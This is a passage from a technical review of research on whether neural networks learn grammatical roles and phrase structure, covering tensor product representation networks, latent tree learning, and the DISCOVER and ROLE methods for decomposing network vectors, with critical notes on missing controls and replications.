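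Some lists are fairly coherent. Symbol 27 includes *printmaker*, *composer*, *mathematician* and *guitarist*, which Palangi and colleagues interpret as occupations, though it also includes *how* and *strict*. Symbol 6 has *Scotland*, *Cyprus* and *territories* alongside *flexibility* and *freedom*. Their example of a symbol with no identifiable meaning is Symbol 2, which includes *wrong*, *happens*, *God* and *nickname*.

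Symbol 29 evidently has some connection with dates, but a looser one than its label suggests. The researchers call it the "month of the year" symbol because it captures at least some occurrences of every month except *May* and *September*. It captures all occurrences of *March* and *June*, but only 29% of *January* and 25% of *December*. Of the 30 words closest to it, 17 are years, such as 1862 and 1846, and only *March* and *Feb* are months. The others include *kilometre*, *slavery* and *Rhine*. Years also make up most of the closest words for symbol 61.

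In other cases, a grammatical label fits a symbol as well as a semantic one. Palangi and colleagues call symbol 55 "finance / property", and its list of 22 items includes *price*, *value* and *income*, but also *city*, *town*, *village*, *artist* and *detective*. Nineteen of the items are singular nouns, so "singular noun" describes the symbol at least as well. Symbol 11 captures most occurrences of *was*, *is*, *being* and *be*, and symbol 26 captures every *what*. Symbol 36 captures about 70% of *a* and *an*, which are forms of the same determiner, but also 87% of *about*, which shares only its first letter with them. The vectors that the network computes from spelling may be responsible. The predicted division, with meaning in the symbols and grammar in the roles, is therefore at most a tendency.

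The evidence for context is again better than the evidence from lists. In the questions, *who* can be the main question word, a relative pronoun as in *the actor who*, or part of the name *Doctor Who*. The researchers associate these uses with symbols 52, 25 and 98 respectively. As the main question word, *who* gets symbol 52 in all 1,062 occurrences at the start of a question and in all 18 later in a sentence. The 18 later cases are few, but they show that the network is not simply using the position at the start. For the name, 126 occurrences get symbol 98 and 27 wrongly get the question-word symbol. About half of those 27 also select role 1, compared with one of the 126.

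### From wrong symbols to wrong answers

If the network uses these symbols, a wrong symbol should sometimes cause a wrong answer. Palangi and colleagues found a possible example. For the question *What type/genre of TV show is Doctor Who?*, the network assigned *Who* symbol 52, as if it were a question word, and then answered *Time Lord*. That is the Doctor's species, which would be a reasonable answer to a question about who someone is, but not to one about a show's genre.

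They then looked at all nine wrong answers that the network gave when *Who* in the name had the wrong symbol. (They write "symbol 25" for the wrong symbol here, but their other results imply that they mean 52.) Four of the nine, or 44%, were mistakes of the same type, compared with 9% when *Who* had the correct symbol. If each of the nine errors had a 9% chance of being of this type, four or more would occur less than 1% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the researchers do not say how many cases the 9% is based on and seem to have noticed the pattern before counting.

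The figures don't show that the wrong symbol caused the wrong answers, because some questions may be confusing in a way that leads to both. This would be unusually easy to test in TPRN. A researcher could replace the attention to symbol 52 with attention to symbol 98 for that one word, leave everything else unchanged and run the rest of the network. If the answer changed from *Time Lord* to a genre, and the same edit corrected other questions of this kind, the symbol would be the cause. Palangi and colleagues report no such intervention, for this question or for any of the roles. They say that this kind of error analysis "is in its infancy".

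### The missing comparisons

So most of the evidence for the roles depends on a few chosen words. The table lists the six roles that Palangi and colleagues discuss. The values for role 7 follow from the *Doctor Who* counts above.

| Role | Interpretation | Precision | Coverage | Same spelling compared in different contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Determiner | 0.96 | 0.70 of *a*, *an*, *the* | No |
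| 17 | Predicate | 0.82 | 0.04 of verbs | No |
| 10 | Plural | Not reported | Not reported | No |
| 6 | Subject | Not reported | Not reported | No |
| 1 | Question phrase | Not reported | Not reported | Yes, for *who* |
| 7 | Common noun | 0.87 for *Doctor Who* | 0.72 for *Doctor Who* | Yes, for *Doctor Who* |

The researchers do not say whether the network's other 14 roles resemble anything in grammar, so the six they interpret may be the best matches out of 20. With 20 roles and, say, ten grammatical categories, there are 200 possible pairings, and some will probably look like good matches even if the network has learned no grammar. A fair estimate would require choosing the interpretations and thresholds using one set of questions and measuring precision and coverage on another.

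The word alone is also usually enough to identify its part of speech. According to *Part-of-Speech Tagging* (2011), a textbook chapter, a program that ignores context and gives every word its most common tag is correct 90% of the time. A role could therefore reach high precision for verbs or determiners even if it only grouped words by their GloVe vectors. Palangi and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which is to sort the words into 20 groups using those vectors alone and see how well the groups match grammar.

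In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) used controls that would suit TPRN. For each network, they compared the usual probe with one trained only on the word vectors, before any context had affected them, and counted only the difference as evidence about context. Another control let the probe also use one or two neighbouring words on each side, which shows how much a network gains from words further away. A single neighbouring word would probably be enough to interpret the *Who* in *Doctor Who*.

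Their third control replaced one network's trained weights above the word vectors with random ones. The TPRN equivalent would be to look for roles in a network that has not yet learned to answer questions. Words with similar GloVe vectors would still tend to select the same roles there, because the role attention is a smooth function of those vectors. A match with grammar would have to be better than in this untrained network to count as a result of learning the task.

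Palangi and colleagues do not report a second training run. The roles start out interchangeable, so another run would probably not put plurals in role 10 again, but it might put them in some other role. Checking this would show how much the result depends on the random values training starts from. The researchers expect different networks to arrive at similar representations. They note that image networks typically learn similar early features, and argue that good language networks should likewise learn the regularities linguists describe, since these are useful for many tasks. This prediction is plausible, but a single trained network can't confirm it.

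### An approximate grammar and children's learning

Palangi and colleagues call the match with linguistic concepts approximate and claim that TPRN "learns significant aspects of grammar" without labelled text. The determiner role and the *Doctor Who* results support a limited version of this claim, that the network groups some words in ways linguists would recognise and sometimes uses context to do so. There is much weaker evidence that it learned a general category of plural, subject or predicate.

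The researchers think TPRN's results make it more plausible that the abstract categories of linguistic theory describe what is in speakers' minds. Children learn their first language without anyone labelling nouns or subjects for them, while doing other things such as answering questions. TPRN developed something like grammatical categories in a comparable setting.

The argument has some force against the view that a learner could acquire such categories only from explicit instruction in grammar. But TPRN and children learn under different conditions. TPRN started with GloVe vectors, which already reflected patterns in a very large amount of written text, and it trained on tens of thousands of questions with the exact position of the correct answer marked. Children begin with speech, have to discover the words themselves and rarely get such precise corrections. The network also had a separate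 set of slots for roles and a penalty that favoured using one at a time. If children have nothing comparable, they might learn differently, and if they do have something comparable, part of what the argument is meant to explain was there from the start. Even a perfect match would only show that one kind of learner can arrive at these categories, and it would take experiments with children to find out whether they do too.

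## Other networks built to invent roles or phrase trees

If TPRN's roles reflect something general about learning language rather than accidents of one training run, other networks that have to invent their own structure should develop similar roles. Researchers built several such networks between 2017 and 2021. Some, like TPRN, had to invent roles, while others had to work out how to group the words of a sentence into phrases. Their task scores are now only of historical interest, but comparisons between the networks are still relevant to this question.

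### Roles for writing captions

In *Tensor Product Generation Networks for Deep NLP Modeling*, Huang, Smolensky and colleagues (2017) trained a network to caption photographs using COCO, a set of 123,287 images with at least five human captions each. The Tensor Product Generation Network (TPGN) unbinds words from roles as it writes, whereas TPRN binds them as it reads. One LSTM holds a matrix S for the caption, which it first computes from the image. A second LSTM produces an unbinding vector u for each word. Multiplying the two gives a filler vector, f = S u, and the network outputs the word whose GloVe vector has the largest dot product with f.

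To write *Jay saw Kay*, an ideal network of this kind would unbind the subject, then the verb, then the object. Training does not require this. S also changes from word to word, so the network could in principle keep u constant and produce each word by changing only S.

TPGN has no fixed list of roles, because its unbinding vectors can vary continuously. The researchers therefore looked for roles afterwards using k-means, a standard method for grouping nearby vectors into clusters. They built the clusters from about 1.2 million unbinding vectors, then assigned each word of 5,000 new captions to the nearest cluster.

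With two clusters, one produced mostly the words of noun phrases (nouns, pronouns, articles and adjectives), and the other produced mostly verbs, prepositions, conjunctions and adverbs. About 96% of the words fit this division, excluding the first word of each caption, which could come from either cluster. Always guessing the noun-phrase cluster would be right for 70%. However, captions such as *a man standing in a room with a suitcase* are very regular. After *a*, the next word is almost always a noun or an adjective, and the network receives the previous word as input.

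With ten clusters, which the researchers interpreted by reading 100 captions, the match was looser. Three clusters each consisted mostly of one part of speech: 90% determiners, 88% nouns and 91% prepositions. Verbs had no cluster of their own, and the cluster with the most verbs was 37% verbs and 36% prepositions. Two more clusters reflected word position rather than grammar, because one produced the first word of every caption and the other produced the second. The LSTM that makes the unbinding vectors always starts from a vector of zeros, which may be enough to set the first word apart.

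Huang and colleagues also report that 1,000 of the unbinding vectors fall into 17 regions, and that on average 76.3% of the words in a region share a part of speech. They do not explain how they drew the regions. If they used the part-of-speech labels, the figure overstates how well the regions match parts of speech.

Huang, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *Attentive Tensor Product Learning*, tested whether unbinding vectors are useful for grammatical analysis. They trained one network to encode a sentence and another, called ATPL, to reproduce the sentence from the encoding. This training requires no grammatical labels. For each word, ATPL blends the columns of a fixed matrix into an unbinding vector. The researchers then trained a tagger on these vectors, using labelled text from the Penn Treebank, a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles that linguists annotated with parse trees.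 The tagger labelled 97.4% of the words in the test section correctly, compared with 97.3% for the Stanford tagger.

This is weak evidence about the unbinding vectors, because the tagger also received the words, which are usually enough to identify the part of speech. Huang and colleagues do not report how well their tagger does without the vectors, or with random vectors in their place.

The researchers also used the vectors in a parser, which had an F1 of 90.8, compared with 92.1 for an earlier neural parser. When they gave the parser the correct grouping of the words, so that it only had to label each phrase, its F1 rose to 96.5, which shows that its main difficulty was finding the phrases.

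### Roles for arithmetic

In *Enhancing the Transformer with Explicit Relational Encoding for Math Problem Solving* (2019), Schlag, Smolensky and colleagues added roles to a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer keeps a vector for every position in a text and updates it through attention heads, each of which collects information from other positions. In their TP-Transformer, each head also computes a role vector and multiplies the collected information by it, entry by entry. These products are the diagonal of the outer product, so the operation is a form of TPR binding that needs less computation.

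The network learned to solve 56 kinds of mathematics problems, which it read one character at a time. To interpret the roles, the researchers took 128 arithmetic problems and sorted the role vectors from one randomly chosen head into 20 clusters. Digits in numerators and digits in denominators fell into different clusters. In nested fractions, the network gave a numerator role to digits that were written in a denominator but belonged in the numerator of the result. The 7 in (2/3)/(5/7) is an example, because the expression equals (2 × 7)/(3 × 5).

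This is better evidence of structure than a role for determiners, because neither the digit itself nor its distance from the start of the problem determines its role. But the researchers found the pattern by looking at examples and don't report its precision or coverage. Both would be easy to calculate, since a program generated the problems and the correct role of every digit is known.

The roles may have helped the network a little. It solved 81.9% of new problems of familiar kinds, compared with 79.5% for an ordinary transformer. But it also had more weights, and a version with slightly fewer weights than the ordinary transformer scored 80.5%. *Compositional Processing Emerges in Neural Networks Solving Math Problems* (2021) reports a much larger difference for mixed arithmetic, about 83% against 61%, but its TP-Transformer had trained for 1.7 million steps and the ordinary transformer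 for only 700,000.

### Roles for summaries

In *Enriching Transformers with Structured Tensor-Product Representations for Abstractive Summarization*, Jiang, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2021) adapted the TP-Transformer to summarize news articles and other texts. Like TPRN, their version has a list of learned roles, with 50 in each layer. In more than 90% of cases, over 98% of a head's attention went to a single role. The choices were thus nearly one-hot, even without a penalty like TPRN's to encourage this.

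However, each of the eight heads in a layer chooses separately, which allows 50⁸ (about 39 trillion) combinations. The list therefore puts much less pressure on the network to group words than TPRN's 20 roles did. Still, the network with the list wrote better summaries than an ordinary transformer on three of four datasets, by the usual automatic measures, while the earlier design with continuous roles did worst on all four.

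To find out what the roles represented, Jiang and colleagues trained probes to predict properties of the word the network was about to generate. The table gives the F1 scores for the last layer.

| Property | Roles | Fillers | Roles bound to fillers | Ordinary transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 56.0 | 73.9 | 74.5 | 73.3 |
| Grammatical relation, e.g. subject | 60.8 | 86.8 | 86.6 | 86.1 |
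| Semantic role, e.g. agent | 71.8 | 79.2 | 78.2 | 78.1 |
| Type of name, e.g. person | 42.2 | 76.1 | 73.8 | 73.3 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the roles encode grammar and the fillers encode meaning. Consistent with this, the roles are worst at predicting types of names, which depend more on meaning. But some properties may be easier to predict than others, and the fillers predict all four better than the roles do, including the grammatical ones.

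Jiang and colleagues also argue that the roles encode some grammatical information in place of the fillers, because the fillers predict parts of speech less well than an ordinary transformer's vectors. But the fillers do worse only in the first three of the six layers, and slightly better in the other three. The probes show that the roles carry some grammatical information, but not that any single role stands for a category. Jiang and colleagues do not match individual roles to categories the way Palangi and colleagues did for TPRN.

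Learned roles have carried some grammatical information across several tasks and network designs, but each study measured it differently. Phrase trees are easier to compare across studies because linguists have drawn them for tens of thousands of sentences.

### How a network can learn to choose a tree

A tree-structured network merges two neighbouring words or phrases at a time into a longer phrase, until it has one vector for the whole sentence. Early versions took the merges from a parser. In latent tree learning, the network chooses the merges itself and learns only from its results on another task. The usual task has been textual entailment, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

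Such choices are hard to train. A network normally learns by calculating how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss. But a tiny change usually doesn't alter the choice of merge, so the calculation gives no guidance. Occasionally, a tiny change switches the network to a different tree.

One solution is reinforcement learning. The network samples its merges from its current probabilities and then answers. If the answer is better than its recent average, training makes those merges more likely; otherwise, it makes them less likely. This works for discrete choices, but the training signal is noisy because a single result is used to adjust every merge in the tree.

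*Learning to Compose Task-Specific Tree Structures* (Choi, Yoo and Lee, 2017) uses a different method, the Gumbel-softmax trick. For *the cat sat on*, the network first computes a vector for each possible merge: *the cat*, *cat sat* and *sat on*. It scores each merge by taking the dot product of its vector with a learned query vector, then converts the scores into probabilities, say 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It adds random noise to the logarithm of each probability and picks the merge with the largest sum. The noise is −log(−log u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. With this form of noise, the network picks each merge with exactly the probability it computed.

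If the random numbers are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5, the sums are −0.88, 0.30 and −1.24, so the network merges *cat sat*. As a vector, this choice is (0, 1, 0). To calculate how to change the weights, training replaces this hard choice with a soft one. It exponentiates each sum and divides by the total of the exponentials, which gives (0.20, 0.66, 0.14). These numbers change smoothly with the scores, so the usual calculation works. The mismatch between the hard and soft choices makes the calculated weight changes slightly wrong, but Choi and colleagues found that the method worked well in practice. One of their smaller networks trained in 0.6 hours, compared with a reported three to four days for a similar one that used reinforcement learning. After training, the network leaves out the random numbers and takes the merge with the highest score.

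### Useful trees that are not grammatical

Both kinds of network had done better at textual entailment than similar networks that used trees from a parser, so they might have learned a grammar of their own, perhaps one more useful than the parser's. Williams, Drozdov and Bowman (2017), in *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?*, checked this by rebuilding both. They called the version with reinforcement learning RL-SPINN and the one with the Gumbel-softmax trick ST-Gumbel, and trained each five times with different starting values and settings.

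They compared trees by F1, this time based on the phrases that two trees share. The table gives the best accuracy on the entailment test, the average F1 against the Penn Treebank and the average F1 between runs.

| | Accuracy | F1 with treebank | F1 between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-Gumbel | 69.5 | 19.0 | 49.9 |
| RL-SPINN | 67.3 | 13.2 | 92.7 |
| Network trained to copy a parser's trees | 68.1 | 54.3 | 73.2 |
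| Random trees | 68.0 | 21.3 | 32.6 |
| LSTM without trees | 69.1 | – | – |

ST-Gumbel was the most accurate, but its trees matched the treebank no better than random ones. It often grouped words that do not belong together, such as *we briefly* and *discussed the*. Good results on the task did not depend on human-like phrases. A network given random trees was right 68.0% of the time, compared with 68.2% for an otherwise identical network given trees from a parser.

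The trees from different runs of ST-Gumbel agreed with one another more than random trees would, so the runs had learned some of the same patterns. They merged the first two words of a sentence 77% of the time, which is sensible for *the cat* but not for *Kings frequently*. They also tended to join *not* to the next word, which is closer to a grammatical rule, though it produces phrases such as *not at* from *not at all*. The runs also tended to build shallow trees. Williams and colleagues suggest that these help because each word passes through fewer merges, which makes its content easier to preserve.

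RL-SPINN's runs agreed almost perfectly, but on a trivial rule. Whatever the words were, they merged the first two, then added each following word in order. A network can learn this by merging whenever a merge is possible, so high agreement between runs is not enough to show that a network has learned grammar.

### Trees from predicting the next word

Language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text, gave better results. The Parsing-Reading-Predict Network (PRPN) learns a "syntactic distance" for each gap between neighbouring words, and uses these distances to control which earlier words it draws on to predict the next one. Splitting the sentence at the largest distance, then splitting each part in the same way, gives a tree. Because the distances are continuous, the network can learn them by ordinary gradient descent.

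PRPN's designers reported trees that resembled the treebank's, but they had tuned the network on what were effectively the test sentences and had also trained it on them, though without their trees. Htut, Cho and Bowman (2018) identified these problems in *Grammar Induction with Neural Language Models*. They ran the published code five times with the test sentences kept separate and found that the result held up. The version tuned for language modelling had an average F1 of 37.4 on sentences of all lengths, compared with 21.3 for random trees. In its best run, it found 64% of the noun phrases, compared with 22% for random trees.

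The choice of training text does not explain PRPN's advantage over ST-Gumbel. When Htut and colleagues trained PRPN to predict words in the entailment sentences, its average F1 was between 35 and 38, depending on the version. Predicting words may reward knowledge of phrases more than judging entailment does, but the two networks also differ in design.

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Neurons*, built the expected shape of phrases into an LSTM. An ordinary LSTM can erase any entry of its memory independently. Their ON-LSTM puts the entries in order, and to erase one it must also erase all those before it. It calculates how much of each entry to keep by adding up a set of shares from left to right. With three entries, for example, shares of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 give running totals of 0.1, 0.8 and 1.0. The network keeps those fractions of the entries, so it erases 1.1 entries in total.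 Erasing a lot suggests that a long phrase has just ended, so the researchers first split each sentence at the word where the network erased the most.

The trees from ON-LSTM's second layer had an average F1 of 47.7 over five runs. The first and third layers reached only 20.0 and 36.6. Without a treebank, one would not know which layer to use.

A useful baseline for these scores is the right-branching tree, in which every phrase runs to the end of the sentence, as in *(the (cat (sat down)))*. English sentences tend to have this shape, so a rule that always produces it can score well. Htut and colleagues report an F1 of 16.5 for this rule, but Shen and colleagues report 39.8 on the same test set. Punctuation may explain the difference. If a full stop counts as a word, every phrase in a right-branching tree includes it, whereas verb phrases in the treebank end before it. PRPN's 37.4 is far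 above the first figure but below the second. *Unsupervised Recurrent Neural Network Grammars* (2019) also found PRPN to be strong at this task, but notes that papers evaluate so differently that their scores are hard to compare.

Dyer, Melis and Blunsom (2019), in *A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing*, then showed that ON-LSTM's special design was hardly needed. They took an ordinary LSTM, summed the values of its forget gates, which control how much memory it keeps, and applied the same splitting method. The F1 was 47.0, against 47.7 for ON-LSTM, although ON-LSTM was further ahead on sentences of ten words or fewer (65.1 against 60.1).

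Dyer and colleagues also found that the splitting method is biased towards right-branching trees. At each split, it puts the word with the highest score at the start of the right-hand part. When they put this word at the end of the left-hand part instead, the F1 for the same LSTM fell from 47.0 to 33.8. So although the network was given no grammar, the method for reading its trees contained an assumption that suits English. The network still contributed a good deal, since the original method has an expected F1 of only 19.9 with random scores.

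### Agreement between runs

In the studies of PRPN and ON-LSTM, F1 varied little over five runs for the best versions of both models. The runs could still have produced different trees, because two trees can each match half of the treebank's phrases without matching the same half. For this reason, Williams and colleagues compared the runs with each other directly.

The role studies lack even the simpler check. Huang and colleagues do not report a second run for TPGN or ATPL. Schlag and colleagues interpret the roles of one head in one network, and Jiang and colleagues give probe scores for a single trained network. As with TPRN, we don't know which of these roles would appear again in a second run.

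Role numbers can differ between runs, so a researcher could compare two runs by checking whether both put the same pairs of words in the same role. The rate of agreement would have to be higher than for random groupings and for groupings of the GloVe vectors, which are the same in every run.

RL-SPINN's trivial trees are a reason to interpret the result cautiously. TPGN's role for the first word of a caption would probably also appear in every run, because the LSTM that produces the unbinding vectors starts every caption from the same state. A recurring role is good evidence of learned grammar only if neither a word's spelling nor its position could explain it.

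## Recurrent networks rebuilt from roles and fillers

TPRN, TPGN and the TP-Transformer have roles built into their design. An ordinary recurrent network, such as an LSTM, ends with a single vector that its design doesn't divide into parts. In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) tested whether such vectors are TPRs anyway. They rebuilt the vectors from fillers and roles and checked whether the network could still do its task with the rebuilt ones.

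### How the rebuilding works

The networks have two halves. An encoder reads a sequence of digits and produces a vector of 60 numbers, and a decoder writes the output using only that vector. In the simplest task, the output is a copy of the input, so the vector has to contain every digit and its place. Most of the halves are GRUs (gated recurrent units), a simpler relative of the LSTM. The data consisted of 50,000 different sequences of one to six digits, of which the researchers kept 5,000 for testing. The analysis then has four steps:

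1. Train the network on its task and freeze it, so that its weights no longer change. Record the encoder's vector for every sequence.
2. Choose a role scheme, which turns each sequence into a list of filler-role pairs. The fillers are the digits.
3. Train a separate model to reproduce the recorded vectors from these pairs. It has 20 numbers for each filler and 20 for each role. It combines them into a TPR and applies a linear map that turns the TPR's 400 numbers into 60. Training adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors and the map to reduce the mean squared error.
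4. Give the rebuilt vectors to the network's own decoder, without any further training, and count how often the whole output is correct.

The approximation accuracy is the share of correct outputs in the last step. McCoy and colleagues called the model in the third step a Tensor Product Decomposition Network, and the method is now known as DISCOVER. The fourth step is needed because the squared error is hard to interpret. A small error could remove information the decoder needs, and a large one could be harmless.

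The linear map was essential. Without it, approximation accuracy for a network that reverses sequences never exceeded 0.1%. Accuracy also rose with each dimension added to the role vectors, up to six, and then levelled off. Algebraically, this is expected if the network uses six linearly independent roles, one for each position.

### Six role schemes

The table shows the roles that six schemes assign to the digits of 3116.

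| Role scheme | 3 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
| Right-to-left | 4th from end | 3rd from end | 2nd from end | last |
| Bidirectional | 1st, 4th from end | 2nd, 3rd from end | 3rd, 2nd from end | 4th, last |
| Neighbouring items | start and 1 | 3 and 1 | 1 and 6 | 1 and end |
| Tree position | L | RLL | RLR | RR |
| Bag of words | same | same | same | same |

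The tree scheme groups digits by repeating one step. It joins the smallest digit other than the last to the digit on its right, then treats the pair as if it were that right-hand digit. This groups 3116 as (3 ((1 1) 6)). The role RLL is the position reached by going right, left, left from the top of the tree.

A role scheme implies equations that a network's vectors may not satisfy. McCoy and colleagues give the example 462 − 46 = 392 − 39, where each number stands for the vector of a digit sequence. With left-to-right roles, both sides reduce to "2 in third place", so the equation must hold. With right-to-left roles, it need not hold, because adding a final 2 changes the role of every digit before it. A good fit with left-to-right roles is informative because no choice of filler and role vectors can exactly rebuild vectors that violate the equation.

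### Roles depend on the task

McCoy and colleagues trained networks on four tasks. For the input 340, the correct outputs are 340 for copying, 043 for reversing, 034 for sorting and 304 for interleaving, which takes digits alternately from the left and right ends. The table gives approximation accuracy in percent for networks that read and write from left to right, averaged over five training runs.

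| Task | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Neighbours | Tree | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 87 | 11 | 99 | 28 | 25 | 0 |
| Reverse | 6 | 99 | 100 | 18 | 20 | 0 |
| Interleave | 27 | 18 | 99 | 63 | 36 | 0 |
| Sort | 90 | 90 | 92 | 88 | 89 | 89 |

The roles that best rebuild a network's vectors suit the task it learned. A network that reverses sequences has to start with the last digit, and each digit's position from the end is almost enough to rebuild its vectors. Interleaving uses both ends of the sequence, and neither position from the start nor position from the end works alone. Sorting doesn't depend on the order of the input, and a bag of words does nearly as well as any other scheme. The other schemes also score around 90%, because each can act as a bag of words by giving all its roles the same vector.

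The number of available roles does not explain these results. The neighbour scheme has 121 possible roles for digits and the bidirectional scheme only 21, yet the neighbour scheme does worse on every task. In 2026, McCoy and colleagues replicated the finding with ten new GRUs trained to reverse sequences of letters. The lowest approximation accuracy with bidirectional roles was 99.98%. Zhang and McCoy likewise found near-perfect accuracy for recurrent networks with left-to-right roles.

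The role scheme can also explain one of the copying network's mistakes. The network was right more than 99% of the time overall, but McCoy and colleagues noticed that it failed on most single-digit sequences. In the bidirectional scheme, the digit in such a sequence is both first and last, a role that never occurs in longer sequences. Only ten single-digit sequences exist, so the network had almost no chance to learn this role.

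### The decoder matters more than the encoder

The researchers also combined three kinds of encoder with three kinds of decoder. Besides the left-to-right GRUs, they used two-way networks, which work from both ends, and tree networks, which follow the digit trees described above. The table shows six of the nine combinations for copying.

| Encoder | Decoder | Network's own accuracy | Best role scheme | Approximation accuracy |
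|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | Left-to-right | 99.9 | Bidirectional | 99.2 |
| Tree | Left-to-right | 98.1 | Bidirectional | 86.5 |
| Tree | Tree | 98.9 | Tree | 95.8 |
| Left-to-right | Tree | 97.9 | Tree | 88.1 |
| Left-to-right | Two-way | 94.9 | Bidirectional or neighbours | 40.0 |
| Two-way | Two-way | 83.4 | Bidirectional | 17.9 |

The best scheme depends on the decoder. The fourth row is the most relevant to learning structure without a grammar. That encoder read plain digits from left to right and never received a tree, but it learned to store each digit by its tree position because the decoder required this. However, the researchers gave the decoder the shape of each tree, so the training set-up still included the structure.

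None of the six schemes worked for the networks with two-way decoders. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the fully two-way network may have no robust way to represent order, since it copied only 83.4% of sequences correctly. That explanation is less convincing for the network in the fifth row, which copied 94.9% correctly while the best scheme reached only 40%. Its vectors must encode order somehow, perhaps with roles that none of the six schemes uses. A poor fit is evidence against the schemes tested, but it does not show that a network lacks structure.

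### Sentence encoders of the time

McCoy and colleagues next applied the method to four published networks that turn an English sentence into one vector. InferSent and SPINN were trained on textual entailment, Skip-thought on predicting neighbouring sentences, and the Stanford sentiment network on rating film reviews. For these networks, the fillers are words.

The networks had no decoder to write the sentence out again, so the researchers replaced the fourth step with a different test. They trained a classifier on each network's original vectors, froze it, and measured how often it gave the same answer for the rebuilt vectors. The tasks were judging sentiment, recognising paraphrases, rating how similar two sentences are, and entailment. On the first three, a bag of words did about as well as any other scheme. For example, average agreement for SPINN was 74% with a bag of words and between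 73% and 76% with the others. The table shows percentage agreement for entailment.

| Network | Left-to-right | Tree | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 77 | 77 | 71 |
| SPINN | 72 | 76 | 58 |
| Stanford sentiment | 48 | 67 | 49 |
| Skip-thought | 37 | 36 | 37 |

Skip-thought's 37% is close to chance for three possible answers, so the method failed for that network. The researchers call the gains from structured roles modest, which is fair for InferSent, but tree roles add 18 points for both SPINN and the sentiment network. Those two networks are designed to combine words along the branches of a tree, so they did not have to discover tree structure.

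McCoy and colleagues found slightly more structure when they used more controlled sentences. They tested whether sentence vectors satisfied equations such as *I see now* − *I see* = *you know now* − *you know*, which hold only under certain role schemes. The vectors of all four networks came closest to satisfying the equations for bidirectional roles and were furthest from satisfying those for a bag of words. The researchers therefore suggest that the vectors are mostly bags of words with incomplete information about structure added, although a scheme they did not test might fit better.

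They think the training tasks are responsible. Just as a network that sorts digits discards their order, a network that judges entailment may discard much of the word order if it can do well without it. An earlier model that ignores word order had reached high accuracy on the same entailment data, and the results of Williams and colleagues with random trees also suggest this explanation. If this is right, whether a neural network learns grammar depends on whether its training task rewards doing so.

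### Tree positions in BERT

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, applied the method to BERT, a transformer that learned by predicting hidden words. BERT keeps a vector for every word, so they used the vector of a marker at the start of the input to represent the sentence. They rebuilt that vector separately at each of BERT's 12 layers. They took the tree roles for the analysis from a parser, and BERT never received them.

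In layers 5 to 12, tree roles gave the lowest error, 5% to 15% lower than left-to-right roles and 17% to 30% lower than a bag of words. Jawahar and colleagues conclude that BERT implicitly uses a tree-based scheme. As a control, they also assigned roles from random trees. In layer 9, the error was 0.0249 with the parser's trees, 0.0338 with random trees and 0.0355 with a bag of words, so the benefit came from grouping the words correctly, not just from using tree-shaped roles.

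The smaller margins are less reliable. Bidirectional roles contain all the information in left-to-right roles and should never fit worse, yet their error was higher in every layer. In layer 12, the error was 0.0334 for bidirectional roles, 0.0305 for left-to-right roles and 0.0278 for tree roles, so the first gap was slightly larger than the second. Some of the differences between schemes must therefore come from how well each scheme was fitted. Jawahar and colleagues also measured only the error and did not feed the rebuilt vectors into any later part of BERT. Their result is evidence that the vectors reflect how words group into phrases, but not that BERT can work with the rebuilt vectors. The trees were also unlabelled, so a role such as "left, right" gives a word's position but not a category such as subject.

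### Letting a second network find the roles

In all these studies, a person had to devise the role scheme first. *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (Soulos, McCoy and colleagues, 2019) removed that requirement. Its Role Learner (ROLE) is a network that learns its own roles to describe another network's vectors.

ROLE has a list of 50 role vectors with no preset meaning. An LSTM reads the input in both directions and gives each word an attention value for each role, with the 50 values adding up to 1. As in TPRN, the word's role vector is the average of the role vectors in the list, weighted by these values. The remaining steps are the same as before.

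Two penalties, adapted from TPRN's, push each word towards a single role. A third discourages two words from sharing a role. For each role, it sums the attention s received from all words and adds a penalty of (s(1 − s))². The penalty is zero when no word or exactly one word fully selects the role (s = 0 or 1), and 4 when two words do (s = 2). These penalties affect only ROLE, since the network under study has already finished training without them. In TPRN, the penalty shaped the same network that the researchers later interpreted.

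In a shorter workshop version of their paper, Soulos and colleagues first tested whether ROLE could find known roles by running it on encoders they had built as TPRs. ROLE recovered left-to-right roles perfectly. For tree roles, its approximation accuracy was 98.61%, almost equal to the encoder's own 98.62%, but its roles only partly matched the true ones, scoring 0.815 on a scale where 1 means an identical grouping. ROLE can therefore rebuild vectors almost perfectly with roles that differ from the ones the encoder uses.

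### The command language

The main test was SCAN, an artificial language of 20,910 commands built from 13 words, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published in 2018. A network has to translate each command into a sequence of actions. *Jump and run twice* becomes JUMP RUN RUN. The word *after* reverses the order, so *jump left after walk twice* becomes WALK WALK, then a left turn, then JUMP. *Jump around left* means repeating a left turn and a jump four times.

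The researchers trained an ordinary GRU encoder and decoder connected by a vector of 100 numbers. The network translated 98.47% of the test commands correctly. The researchers then compared ROLE with the hand-written schemes.

| Role scheme | Approximation accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| ROLE, blended roles | 94.8 |
| ROLE, one role per word, model refitted | 92.4 |
| ROLE, one role per word, model not refitted | 81.7 |
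| Neighbouring words | 44.0 |
| Bidirectional | 10.7 |
| Right-to-left | 7.0 |
| Left-to-right | 6.7 |
| Bag of words | 4.5 |
| Tree position | 4.3 |

The second row is the fairest comparison with the hand-written schemes, because those schemes also give each word exactly one role. The gap is still very large, probably because a word's position in the whole command is a poor guide to its function. The third word is an action in *jump and run twice* but a connecting word in *jump left after walk twice*. Without ROLE, an analyst who had tried only the six obvious schemes could have concluded that the network's vectors were not TPRs.

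### What the discovered roles meant

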